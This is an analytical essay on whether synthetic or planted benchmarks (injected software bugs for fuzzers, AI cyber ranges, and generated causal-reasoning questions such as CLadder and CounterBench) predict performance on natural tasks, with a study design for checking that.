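*On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) tested this substitute with ten fuzzers on 24 programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each fuzzer ran 20 times on each program, for 23 hours per run. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports, which automatic sorting and two engineers reduced to 235 different bugs.

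Böhme and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.91 between coverage and the number of bugs found within each program. But when they ranked the ten fuzzers by each measure, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.50. Even when two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with higher coverage found fewer bugs on typically 10 to 20 per cent of programs.

The first correlation tracks coverage and bugs over the course of a run. Both totals can only go up, so they were almost bound to correlate highly. The second compares different fuzzers after the same amount of time, which is the comparison someone choosing a fuzzer needs. *UNIFUZZ* (2020) likewise found that most correlations between coverage and the number of distinct bugs were below 0.60.

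One might conclude that coverage is a mediocre guide to finding bugs. Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In Bugs We Trust?*, considered another explanation, which was that the ranking by real bugs was itself unreliable. (Böhme was one of the researchers on this study too.) They repeatedly split a set of programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. They did this with Magma and with most of the earlier data, which came from Google's testing platform, FuzzBench. These are the average rank correlations:

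| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs found | Bugs found | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs found | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Fuzzers' code coverage and bug counts on half of a benchmark's programs can each be used to predict how the fuzzers rank by bugs found on the other half. Coverage was the better predictor on FuzzBench, and the two were about equally good on Magma. Bugs are rare, so a fuzzer's bug ranking can depend on whether the sample happens to include a few programs that suit it, whereas every program has thousands of pieces of code that count towards coverage.

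Correcting for unreliability in both measures raises the correlation between coverage and bugs to 0.89 on Magma and to more than 1 on FuzzBench. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the FuzzBench figure mainly shows how rough these estimates are with only nine fuzzers. But noise in the measurement of real bugs could explain most of the disagreement that Böhme and colleagues found between the two measures.

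The agreement between the halves suggests that fuzzer rankings from two full sets of programs like FuzzBench's would correlate at about 0.54. Even a perfect predictor would then be expected to correlate at only about 0.74 with the bug ranking from one such set, so an injected-bug test that reached 0.6 would be doing quite well. With a single program there is almost nothing to predict, since the bug rankings on two individual FuzzBench programs had an average correlation of 0.07.

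Coverage is also a baseline, as general capability is for language models. In Bundt and colleagues' experiments, the fuzzer with the highest coverage also found the most injected bugs in 10 of the 16 Rode0day programs. Injected-bug scores may therefore mostly reflect coverage. To justify inserting bugs, an evaluator would want to show that these scores predict the discovery of real bugs better than coverage does on the same programs.

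### Detectors that read the code

A detector that reads code instead of running it doesn't have to reach a flaw, so the flaw's distance from the main path should matter much less. How the flaw looks in the code matters more. The detectors in the study by He and colleagues read code without running it, and they were nearly perfect on inserted bugs but missed most real ones.

LAVA's flaws would be poor test items for such a detector. Bundt and colleagues note that injected code can have obviously machine-generated variable names and can do things that make no sense in the rest of the program. A language model might flag code that compares a few ignored bytes with an arbitrary number simply because no programmer would have written it. Its score would then be weak evidence of whether it can recognise a calculation that goes wrong for very large files.

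A flaw made by deleting a check leaves fewer traces than one made by adding code. *EvilCoder* (2020) contrasts its own changes to existing code with LAVA's additions. A detector has to notice that the check is missing, which seems closer to what a human reviewer does, since programmers often forget checks too. But an evaluator who deletes checks without running the program may not know whether the result is dangerous, because other code might already reject bad inputs.

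The best injected flaws for testing a fuzzer may therefore differ from the best for testing a detector. Odd variable names don't affect a fuzzer, but testing it requires flaws at realistic distances from the main path and with realistic conditions. For a detector, a flaw one step from the main path can be a good test if it looks like an ordinary mistake. With real flaws, both kinds of tool would also have to handle complicated conditions. Bundt and colleagues point out that real bugs usually depend on calculations with several separate parts of an input, while LAVA's original bugs depend on one unaltered value. A detector that looks at one function at a time might see only part of such a calculation.

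### The AI Cyber Challenge

Systems that combine language models with fuzzers might be less affected by the weaknesses of any one kind of injected flaw. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested such systems on software that contained both planted and real flaws. This design is close to ideal for testing whether scores on planted flaws predict performance on real ones, because the programs, the time limit and the competing systems were the same for both.

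According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the AI Cyber Challenge used open-source projects that OSS-Fuzz already covered, while DARPA's earlier competition for automated systems, which ran from 2014 to 2016, used simplified programs. Experts made the planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge by hand to reflect real ones, according to *PatchIsland* (2026). Systems had to work without human help, and could also score points for finding and repairing flaws that nobody had planted. The organisers checked the repairs by hand after the competition.

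Bugs that experts write by hand ought to be more realistic than LAVA's, but this is hard to confirm. Bundt and colleagues found that hand-made bugs were about as difficult for fuzzers as those from improved versions of LAVA. However, the Rode0day targets they used contained only four hand-made bugs, all in a small program that evaluates mathematical expressions.

In the final, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and 18 previously unknown ones. This shows that systems able to find planted flaws can also find unknown ones in the same software, which Bundt and colleagues' results with fuzzers had not shown. But because the totals combine all seven systems, they don't show whether the system that found the most planted flaws also found the most unknown ones.

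Answering that question requires each system's count of planted and real flaws. Zhang and colleagues, who wrote *SoK*, had full access to the competition data, so the comparison should be possible, but it would be noisy. Suppose one system has a 40 per cent chance of finding each of 18 real flaws and another has a 30 per cent chance. If the finds are independent, the weaker system will find more flaws about one time in five. With only seven systems, several pairs could swap ranks by chance.

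Systems might also rank differently on planted and real flaws because the planted ones may be easier to reach by fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing these projects before the competition, so it had probably already exposed the real flaws that ordinary fuzzing finds easily, but not the planted ones, which were new. Systems that relied mainly on fuzzing could therefore rank higher on planted flaws than on the remaining real ones, where being better at understanding code could help more. The published totals neither support nor rule this out.

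A system's final score also depends on how reliably its software runs. Zhang and colleagues describe a persistent gap between what the systems' techniques could do and how reliably the systems worked. A system with excellent techniques might score lower than a more reliable rival on both planted and real flaws. Its two scores would then agree partly because the same software failures lowered both. Testing whether scores on planted flaws predict the quality of the techniques would require excluding tasks on which a system broke down.

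### Past flaws and simulated networks

Evaluators can also test AI agents on real flaws that have since been fixed. CyberGym, a 2025 benchmark, has more than 1,500 of them from open-source projects. An agent gets the code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. A program then checks whether the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one. Like Magma, CyberGym uses real flaws and still gives the evaluator a way to mark the answers.

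This avoids the most artificial features of LAVA's flaws, but CyberGym's flaws have their own reachability bias because they come from OSS-Fuzz, where a fuzzer had triggered each one at least once. The collection therefore omits flaws that no fuzzer can reach or that do harm without causing a visible error. The agent is also given a rough description of the flaw, so the test provides little evidence of how many false alarms it would raise in a program without one. The flaws and their fixes are public, so a model may remember some of them from training. A high score would be good evidence that an agent can reach a known flaw, which is only part of finding an unknown one.

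The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, also uses simulated computer networks called ranges. A range contains planted weaknesses that a model has to exploit one after another to reach a goal. Reachability applies to the network as well as to the code, because a model can reach later weaknesses only by getting past the earlier ones. A model that gets stuck at the third step gets no credit for being good at the tenth. The ranking of two models could therefore reverse if the designers reordered the steps or started each model at several points along the way.

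The institute cautions that its ranges lack active defenders. In a real network, staff or security software may notice unusual activity and cut off an intruder. A model that tries hundreds of things at random can do as well on an undefended range as one that acts carefully, but a defender would probably catch the first model sooner. The scores are therefore too high as a forecast for defended networks, and the ranking of the models could also be wrong. To find out how much this matters, an evaluator could run the same models on the same range with and without automatic alarms that end an attempt, and compare the rankings.

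## Patterns that a task generator leaves in its questions

LAVA's flaws favoured fuzzers good at matching fixed numbers, whether or not they were good at finding real flaws. Generated questions can have the same weakness if they contain a generator shortcut, a regularity that lets a model find the answer without the intended reasoning. Generating new questions doesn't remove the shortcut, because the generator builds them by the same rules.

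Memorising particular questions is a different problem. Malek and colleagues took 97 famous puzzles and made small edits that made them trivial. In one puzzle, chameleons come in three colours, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour. The original has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and the answer is no. The edited version has 15 purple and 15 yellow ones, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. Strong models of the time did well on the original puzzles and poorly on the easy versions. They did better when the same easy problem was about football fans, so they had probably memorised the originals.

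If the generator itself made changes of this kind, a model that had learned a shortcut would still do well, because the shortcut would still work. It would do badly only when someone else wrote questions that needed the same reasoning. A model with the intended skill would do well on both sets of questions.

### CLadder

In 2023, Jin and colleagues released CLadder, which generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. It picks a type of question, a diagram of what affects what, and some probabilities. It then calculates the answer using the formal theory of causation and writes the question in English from templates. More than 20 later studies have used its questions. Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions to find out what a high score shows.

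One common type of question is about the average effect of a treatment, meaning how much likelier an outcome would be if everyone had the treatment than if nobody did. Simply comparing treated and untreated people can give the wrong answer. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 85 to 90 per cent in mild cases and from 40 to 50 per cent in severe ones. If 80 per cent of the treated patients are severe cases, but only 20 per cent of the untreated ones are, then 58 per cent of the treated patients recover and 76 per cent of the untreated, so the drug looks harmful even though it helps in both mild and severe cases.

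CLadder seems to have few questions like this. One can answer nearly all its average-effect questions by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease", even though some give seven probabilities. When nothing else affects both the treatment and the outcome, comparing two numbers is also the correct method, so a model that does this isn't necessarily using a shortcut. But its score doesn't show whether it would detect the problem with the drug.

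Clarke and colleagues found other patterns by reading the generator's code. Some questions are about collider bias, a misleading correlation that appears when one looks only at a selected group. The answer is always no when the question is whether one thing affects another, and always yes when the question is whether it doesn't. The text of these questions gives a correlation, but the generator never uses it to work out the answer.

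The researchers tested how well such patterns predict the answers by training a random forest, a simple statistical model that combines many decision trees. Its inputs included the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether words such as "increase" appeared. The model had no representation of causes, but it answered 87 per cent of questions correctly.

Language models could learn the patterns too. Four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters scored between 52 and 64 per cent on CLadder before training on it. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. All four models scored above 80 per cent after training on 2,000 examples and above 94 per cent after 16,000. They improved at about the same rate despite their different sizes. Clarke and colleagues consider this a sign of superficial learning.

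The researchers also removed parts of the questions. Without the background conditions and the diagram, the answer no longer follows from the formal theory, but removing either or both lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed one or all of the probabilities, accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but almost never did after the word "hard" was removed from "hard-working".

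Clarke and colleagues conclude that the best models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from training data that included its questions.

### Do the strongest models use the shortcuts?

The random forest alone shows that a high CLadder score is weak evidence of causal reasoning. Whether the strongest models actually use its shortcuts is less clear. These are some of the scores in per cent, with the GPT models reasoning before they answer:

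| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 86.8 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 93.5 |
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Effect on those who had the treatment | 99.0 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 58.6 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 93.4 |

Collider bias questions have the simplest shortcut, and a model that had learned it would score 100 per cent on them. GPT-5.2 scored only slightly above chance, and GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't much better. All three models also did worse than the forest on questions about the effect of a treatment on those who had it. But they did well on deterministic counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened under fixed rules, while the forest scored no better than chance. The forest's shortcuts can't explain the models' scores on these,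 although the models might be using some other pattern that the forest's inputs don't capture.

The evidence that models saw CLadder in training is also indirect. Clarke and colleagues point to the many public copies of its questions and to the rise in scores over time, but general improvement would raise scores too. They also cite a report that o4-mini gave CLadder-style output without being prompted to, which is suggestive. When GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering, its score rose from 76.3 to 91.7 per cent, and exposure alone can't explain that gain if the model had the same training in both cases. Clarke and colleagues can rule out memorised answers as the main explanation for the high scores, because GPT-5.5 scored 94.7 per cent on their new questions and between 94.1 and 95.2 per cent on the four sets that Jin and colleagues had released.

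The experiments with missing information are harder to dismiss, but they don't show that the models had learned CLadder's patterns. The models had to answer yes or no. A sensible person without the diagram might assume that nothing important was missing and compare the remaining numbers. Without the numbers, she could still guess from general knowledge whether smoking makes lung disease more likely. Collider-bias questions don't depend on the numbers, but they make up only 4 per cent of the total, so a model that got them all right and guessed the rest at random would score about 52 per cent. The models scored between 61 and 71 per cent. They can therefore guess many answers that they are supposed to calculate, wherever they learned to do so, which makes their scores on the complete questions hard to interpret.

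### CounterBench

A model that can reason about causes should also do well on other tests of that skill. Clarke and colleagues tried CounterBench, a set of 1,200 yes-or-no questions split evenly between the two answers. In *CounterBench*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave the events made-up names so that models couldn't rely on knowledge of the world. For example, suppose that Nuv causes Druk, the absence of Druk causes Plog, and Plog leads through several other events to Wrox. Would Wrox occur without Nuv? It would, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs and leads to Wrox.

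Commercial models scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent in nine tests, about what guessing would achieve. Clarke and colleagues call these frontier models, although they range from the old GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.6 Sol. Clarke and colleagues see the low scores as evidence that high performance on CLadder doesn't generalise.

The prompt may explain some of these scores, because it required a one-word answer. Chen, Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 52.8 per cent with a plain prompt and 75.8 per cent when it had to write out the diagram and work through the question in steps. With a more detailed procedure and worked examples, it scored 89.4 per cent. These instructions make the test easier by supplying part of the method, but GPT-4o can clearly do much better than it did when limited to one-word answers.

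The prompt is less likely to explain the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, 50.3 and 52.1 per cent, because they could work through each question before giving their one-word answer. Both had correctly answered over 93 per cent of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, which are quite similar to these questions. They may have read the questions differently from the answer key, which assumes that an event never happens without its listed causes. Two PhD students scored 97.75 per cent on a sample, so the key is consistent, but they had practice examples and guidelines beforehand. Alternatively, the models may have given the same answer to nearly every question, as GPT-4o mini did in four of CounterBench's five categories. Counting how often each model said yes would help to settle this.

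After training on CLadder, the random forest scored 79.1 per cent on CounterBench. The four open models scored between 59.2 and 71.5 per cent after training on 4,000 CLadder examples. If the commercial models had learned the same patterns, they should also have done better than chance. Clarke and colleagues accept that these models don't seem to rely on the features the forest uses, which fits poorly with the paper's main explanation. The forest's score also suggests that CounterBench has shortcuts of its own.

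A high score on CLadder doesn't guarantee a high score on similar questions in a different set-up, which is a good reason not to treat CLadder as a measure of causal reasoning in general. But both sets of questions are artificial, so the gap in scores between them doesn't show how well either one predicts performance on a natural task, such as helping a doctor judge whether a treatment worked.

### Training on generated puzzles

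Any exposure to CLadder was probably accidental, but developers now deliberately train models on generated tasks. They do this because a generator can supply and mark as many problems as reinforcement learning needs. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides over 100 generators for this purpose, in subjects including algebra, logic and games.

They trained small models on some of the generators and tested them on others, and on the natural mathematics questions in GSM8K and MATH. These are some of the results, in per cent:

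| Model | Trained on generated | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Algorithm puzzles | Generated algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Games | Generated algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Algebra | Generated games | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics | GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | GSM8K | 77.1 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics | MATH | 48.5 | 58.2 |
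| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | MATH | 45.1 | 46.2 |

Gains were often large on other generated tasks but small on natural questions, except for Qwen's gain on MATH. Chance could explain the other three gains on natural questions, since the standard errors are about 1.2 points for each GSM8K score and 0.7 for each MATH score. Anyone who judged the training by its effect on generated algebra would have expected much larger gains on natural questions.

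Some of the improvement may also come from learning to format answers rather than to reason. Training on games raised Qwen's algebra score by 22 points, but in a related experiment it raised the score on an unseen game only from 0 to 3.3 per cent. A reasoning skill learned from games would probably have helped more with the unseen game. Learning to present answers in a form the grader could read would help with algebra, and Stojanovski and colleagues did reward correct formatting. This might also explain part of Qwen's gain on MATH, where the prompt had no worked examples. The GSM8K prompt had eight, which already showed the model how to set out its answers.

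Stojanovski and colleagues didn't test whether the puzzles helped with coding. The closest evidence from software is that training on *SWE-smith*'s inserted bugs helped a model fix real ones, but fixing inserted bugs resembles real work much more than solving puzzles does.

Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, produced a much larger gap. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 3,500 questions about cause and effect, generated by following the method behind an existing test called CaLM. The model's score on CaLM rose from 27.2 to 93.5 per cent, while OpenAI's o3 scored 55.4 per cent. The model's average on three natural mathematics tests rose from 72.7 to 72.9.

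Part of the rise probably came from learning the format, because CaLM requires a probability to four decimal places in a particular layout. Qwen3-235B, a far larger model, scored zero on four of the seven question types, which looks more like a formatting problem than an inability to reason. But the trained model probably learned some of the mathematics too, because it still scored 86.5 per cent on questions chosen so that a simple comparison isn't enough, like the one about the drug. Chen, Chen and Lu don't claim that the model is good at causal inference in general.

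Training like this can lower a correlation even if the model learns a real skill. Suppose six models rank in the same order on a generated test and on real work, so the rank correlation is 1. The developer of the fifth-best model then trains it on the generator, and it comes first on the test without improving at the work. The correlation falls to 0.43, and the model with the highest test score is still only fifth-best at the work.

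This problem will probably grow, because researchers use the same suites for training and testing. *GlyphBench* (2026) trains copies of one small model on games, mathematics or code, then compares their reasoning on Reasoning Gym. The comparison is fair because the copies start out identical, but comparing models from different companies this way would be unfair if one of them had trained on Reasoning Gym.

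### Remedies and their costs

As one remedy, Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping both the generator and its questions private, so that nobody can train on them. But then outsiders can't check the generator for mistakes, as Clarke and colleagues did when they read public code and discovered the fixed answers to collider-bias questions. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the questions to its developer. And privacy doesn't remove shortcuts that a model can guess without practice, such as comparing two numbers. In Lin and colleagues' KUMO, small trained models had done badly outside the setting they practised on. As a compromise, Lin and colleagues made the code public but plan to add new settings to the leaderboard every two months.

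Evaluators could also report how well a simple model does on the same questions. A random forest takes very little compute to train, but someone has to think of the right inputs. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) predicted the answers to many benchmarks from single words and word pairs. According to Clarke and colleagues, it ranked CLadder among the benchmarks least susceptible to this. But words alone probably don't reveal which of two probabilities is larger, so a simple model's failure is only mildly reassuring.

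If the simple model succeeds, other models have little room to score higher. A baseline of 87 per cent leaves only 13 points. Keeping only the questions that the forest got wrong would reduce CLadder from 9,866 questions to about 1,300. Deterministic counterfactuals would then make up 38 per cent of the test instead of 10 per cent, so it would measure something rather different.

Questions with missing information are more useful if the model is allowed to answer that it can't tell. In one of their sets, Chen, Chen and Lu removed two necessary facts from each question and told the model how to report that facts were missing. The model did so 86.5 per cent of the time, but a model that always reported missing facts would have scored 100 per cent. A better test would mix complete and incomplete questions, which requires more runs and someone to check that the incomplete ones have no answer.

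The most informative remedy is probably to have several teams write generators for the same skill. A model that does well on one and badly on the rest has probably learned something specific to that generator. This is expensive, and when two generators give conflicting results, as CLadder and CounterBench do, someone has to work out which is flawed. The teams also need to work independently. The questions in CLadder, CounterBench and the training set by Chen, Chen and Lu all begin with an instruction to imagine "a self-contained, hypothetical world", so a model trained on one would already have seen wording used in the others.

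## Checking prediction where natural answers cannot be graded

All the correlations so far depend on natural tasks that somebody could grade. But evaluators most need planted answers when nobody can reliably grade the natural task, for example when a model finds bugs that experienced reviewers miss. A rank correlation requires each model's score on both tests, so without trustworthy natural scores, nobody can check whether the planted test predicts performance on these tasks.

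### Carrying a result over

Anyone who claims that a planted test is valid for such tasks has to argue from other tasks:

1. On natural tasks that people can grade, models with higher synthetic scores do better.
2. This relation still holds for stronger models and for harder tasks that people can't grade.
3. Therefore models with higher synthetic scores also do better on the tasks that people can't grade.

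An experiment can establish the first premise, but the second is weak because all the evidence for it comes from weaker models or easier tasks. People can often grade a task because it is short, has one right answer, or resembles something they have done before, and any of these features could affect how models rank.

Even among ordinary tasks, synthetic tests made the same way can predict model rankings well for some and poorly for others. *Prompt2Model* (Viswanathan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to generate imitations of three existing test sets, then ranked about ten small models on the imitation and real versions of each. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.64 for questions about a passage and 0.71 for turning Japanese requests into code, but only 0.24 for converting expressions of time into a standard form. Someone who could grade only the first two tasks would probably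 have expected the method to work for the third. Inspecting the generated data might not have revealed the problem, because the Japanese requests were unusually repetitive and still gave the best agreement. With so few models, some of the difference may be due to chance.

Evaluators can test whether a relation holds for stronger models by predicting how past models performed, using only the data available at the time. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) grouped models by the half-year of their release and predicted each group's ability on hard questions from transcripts of its correct answers to easy ones, using the previous group for calibration. In the most accurate method, a language model compared the transcripts of two models at a time. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this method had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 when every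 new model was assumed to be as good as the average earlier one.

The same method failed badly when the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025. In mathematics, its error was 0.24 for three ordinary models from that half-year and 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose abilities it underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. If these units work like those of the Rasch model, an AI model predicted to solve half of a set of problems would have solved 89 to 95 per cent. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts only roughly halved the error. An evaluator at the end of 2024 could not have known that the relation was about to change. The other methods' errors also grew as new models moved further ahead of those used for calibration. The study used existing benchmarks, not planted tasks, but evaluators who rely on planted tasks also have to assume that a relation found in earlier models will hold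 for new ones.

### A study design

A good study on gradable natural tasks can show whether synthetic scores predict performance on those tasks, and whether that relation has held before when the models changed. It can't prove the weak premise, that the relation also holds on tasks whose answers can't be graded.

1. Fix the natural criterion before testing any models, and estimate its reliability. For instance, the criterion might be the share of a company's past bugs that a model finds, and the evaluator can check how well scores on two random halves of the bugs agree.
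2. Choose models from several families, with about the same range of ability as the models that people will be choosing between.
3. Predict the natural scores from a general capability index alone, leaving both tests out of the index.
4. Add the synthetic score and report how much more accurate the predictions become. This is incremental prediction.
5. Keep both formulas unchanged and test them on models released later.
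6. Report the regret, which is the natural score of the best model minus that of the model the synthetic test prefers.

Incremental prediction addresses the same problem as a partial correlation, but gives the result in units a buyer can use, such as percentage points of bugs found. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) made a similar comparison with 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. Zhu predicted each of these four from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77 per cent of the variance in held-out scores, and replacing the average with three factors raised this to 81 per cent. With scores rescaled to a variance of 1, the mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055). The gain was small but probably real, although it reversed with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less accurately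 overall.

A weak general index can make almost any addition look valuable. The first of Zhu's three factors alone explained only 11 per cent of the variance. The gain from using all three would have been nearly twenty times as large if measured against that factor instead of the average. An evaluator should therefore compare her synthetic test with the best general index she can find. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* proposes an index that uses both model size and benchmark results, and reports that this index predicts unseen benchmarks better than indices based on scaling laws do.

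If a general benchmark already predicts performance on a natural task well, another test may add little. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) compared word-association tests with benchmarks of creative writing. Scores on one of these benchmarks, which is based on users' votes, correlated at 0.87 with MMLU-Pro scores. MMLU-Pro alone therefore explains 76 per cent of the variance, and another test can add at most the remaining 24 per cent.

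One of the tests asks for the single word that goes with three others, such as "ice" for cream, skate and water. Like most planted tasks, it has one correct answer per item. Its correlations with three writing benchmarks were between 0.44 and 0.62. When Schapiro and colleagues controlled for MMLU-Pro scores, the correlations fell to between 0.08 and 0.28, and none remained significant. Another test, which asks the model to list ten nouns that are as different as possible, kept significant correlations with all three benchmarks, from 0.39 to 0.68.

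Noise in the criterion reduces the possible gain further, because no test can predict noise. If the criterion has a reliability of 0.85 and the index already explains 76 per cent of the variance, a perfect test would add only 9 points. Even a gain of 4.5 points would be half of what is possible. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) reports gains in this way. In its data on how people value lotteries, expected utility theory achieved 11 per cent of the possible improvement over a naive guess, while a rival theory achieved 95 per cent.

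Testing on later models matters because a random split, which Zhu used, puts models from the same period, and often the same developer, on both sides of the split. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) instead tested several forecasting methods on past models, then used the best one to forecast scores on tests of AI agents.

### An invented example

Suppose a company has tested twenty models on bugs from its own records and fitted two formulas for the percentage of bugs that a model finds:

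- With the index alone, the prediction is the index minus 20.
- With both scores, it is half the index plus half the synthetic score, minus 22.

Five new models then come out:

| Model | General index | Synthetic score | Bugs found (per cent) | Predicted from index | Predicted from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 74 | 55 | 62 | 56 |
| B | 78 | 90 | 60 | 58 | 62 |
| C | 76 | 80 | 61 | 56 | 56 |
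| D | 70 | 62 | 47 | 50 | 44 |
| E | 66 | 70 | 50 | 46 | 46 |

Adding the synthetic score to the index reduces the average prediction error from 4.2 points to 3.0. Model B ranks first on the synthetic test and finds 60 per cent of the bugs. The best model, C, finds 61 per cent, so choosing B gives a regret of 1 point. Model A ranks first on the index, and choosing it gives a regret of 6 points, only slightly below the average of 6.4 for a model picked at random.

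These results look good for the synthetic test, but they depend on one model, A. Without it, both formulas are off by 3.5 points on average. The natural scores are also imprecise. If they come from 200 bugs, each has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so C may not be better than B. The company would need to test more new models, preferably on more bugs, before relying on the synthetic score.

If the company doesn't trust either formula, it could make a weaker assumption. *Hedging on the Frontier* (2026) assumes only that a model that beats another on every benchmark in a set will tend to beat it on the target task too. B is ahead of C, D and E on both the index and the synthetic test, so the company would drop those three. One of them is the best model on the target task, but only by a point. The company would then need some results from the target task to choose between A and B. If nobody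 can grade that task, synthetic scores can shorten the list of models but may not be enough to choose one.

### Waiting for the answers

Some answers that nobody can check today will become checkable later. An evaluator can record models' bug reports now and see which bugs programmers eventually fix. She can also record suspected vulnerabilities and see which ones a project's maintainers confirm, or record judgments about conjectures that mathematicians later prove or refute. She then compares these delayed scores with the models' synthetic scores from the original date. The models may be obsolete by then, but she will know whether synthetic scores predicted performance on tasks that were ungradable at the time. Applying that result to tasks that are still ungradable takes less extrapolation than applying a result from tasks that were gradable from the start.

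Delayed answers introduce a selection effect, because only confirmed findings count. Suppose model A reports 40 simple flaws and 10 subtle ones, while model B reports 20 simple and 40 subtle, and all are real. If maintainers confirm 90 per cent of the simple flaws within a year but only 20 per cent of the subtle ones, A is credited with 38 flaws and B with 26. A planted test that ranked B first would then appear to have failed, even though B found more flaws and more of the subtle ones.

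An unconfirmed report of a flaw may be false, or nobody may have had time to read it. Flaws that no model reported and nobody has found are missing from the data, as in the AI Cyber Challenge. Easier conjectures are probably settled first, so a ranking of models based on the Erdős problems solved so far might not hold for the rest.

Later records can also be wrong. Defect prediction researchers try to forecast which parts of a program contain bugs, and they use later fixes as their answer key. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) found many wrong labels in such data. After it removed them, a model based on a published approach did rather badly. The paper concludes that either an earlier benchmark had ranked the approach too high or the other leading approaches were even worse.

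An evaluator can reduce the selection effect by drawing a random sample of reports from each model, hiding which model wrote them, and paying experts to spend the same amount of time on each. She can then rank the models twice, first counting all the unresolved reports as true and then counting them all as false. If the order stays the same, the unresolved reports matter less to the ranking. Neither step accounts for flaws that every model missed.

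### Regret in Synthics

*SYNTHICS* (Vepsäläinen, 2026) used regret to test whether synthetic data can guide the choice among 20 settings of a standard regression method. The settings differed in how complex the fitted formula could become and how fast the method learned.

The experiment used 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The generator learned from 80 of them how often each operation contains each kind of sub-expression, then produced new equations with similar patterns. It also computed which inputs give valid outputs, to avoid, for example, taking the square root of a negative number. Each equation became a dataset of 300 points. Vepsäläinen ranked the 20 settings on 80 synthetic datasets and applied the top one to data from the 20 remaining Feynman equations, repeating this five times with different random splits. Regret was the loss in R², the share of variance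 that the method explains.

| Data used to choose the setting | Regret (loss in R²) | Average true rank of the chosen setting (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| The Feynman equations themselves | 0.008 | 6.4 |
| Synthics | 0.007 | 6.0 |
| Random equations | 0.009 | 9.9 |
| Pure noise | 0.160 | 19.2 |

Synthics did much better than random equations by rank, and random equations were barely better than picking a setting blindly (an average rank of 10.5). By regret, Synthics and random equations were almost equal. Vepsäläinen explains that many of the best settings perform about equally well, so choosing the tenth-best barely reduces performance. Someone who saw only the ranks would have overestimated the value of making the equations realistic. The noise result shows that a bad synthetic test can be worse than no test. Noise contains nothing to learn, so the settings that learn least probably look best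 on it, and these are poor choices for real equations.

The experiment is a limited test of prediction on natural tasks because a program also generated the "real" data, by putting numbers into textbook equations. Laboratory measurements would include errors and influences that the equations leave out.

### BenchAlign and what preferences miss

A synthetic test usually counts all its questions equally, although some may predict the natural criterion much better than others. Gutierrez and colleagues developed BenchAlign to learn a weight for each question from a known ranking of models. A model's new score is the weighted share of questions it gets right. For every pair of models in which the ranking prefers i to j, training reduces the penalty

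log(1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j)))

where s is the weighted score. The penalty is large if the preferred model scores lower, and close to zero if it scores much higher. The questions don't change, so anyone can apply the weights to a new model without collecting preferences for it.

The data came from the same six-benchmark leaderboard that Sha and Zhao analysed. Reward models, which predict how somebody would rate an answer, simulated the preferences by scoring the leaderboard models' answers to one benchmark, and BenchAlign learned from the other five. Two reward models had learned from people's ratings of helpfulness, and two from GPT-4's ratings of honesty.

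In one test, BenchAlign learned from smaller models and then ranked models with more than 70 billion parameters. In another, it ranked a random tenth of all the models. These are the rank correlations with the simulated preferences, compared with metabench, a shortened benchmark that rewards ordinary accuracy:

| Simulated preference | Metabench, large models | BenchAlign, large models | BenchAlign, random models |
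|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, first reward model | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Helpfulness, second reward model | −0.03 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Honesty, first reward model | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Honesty, second reward model | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

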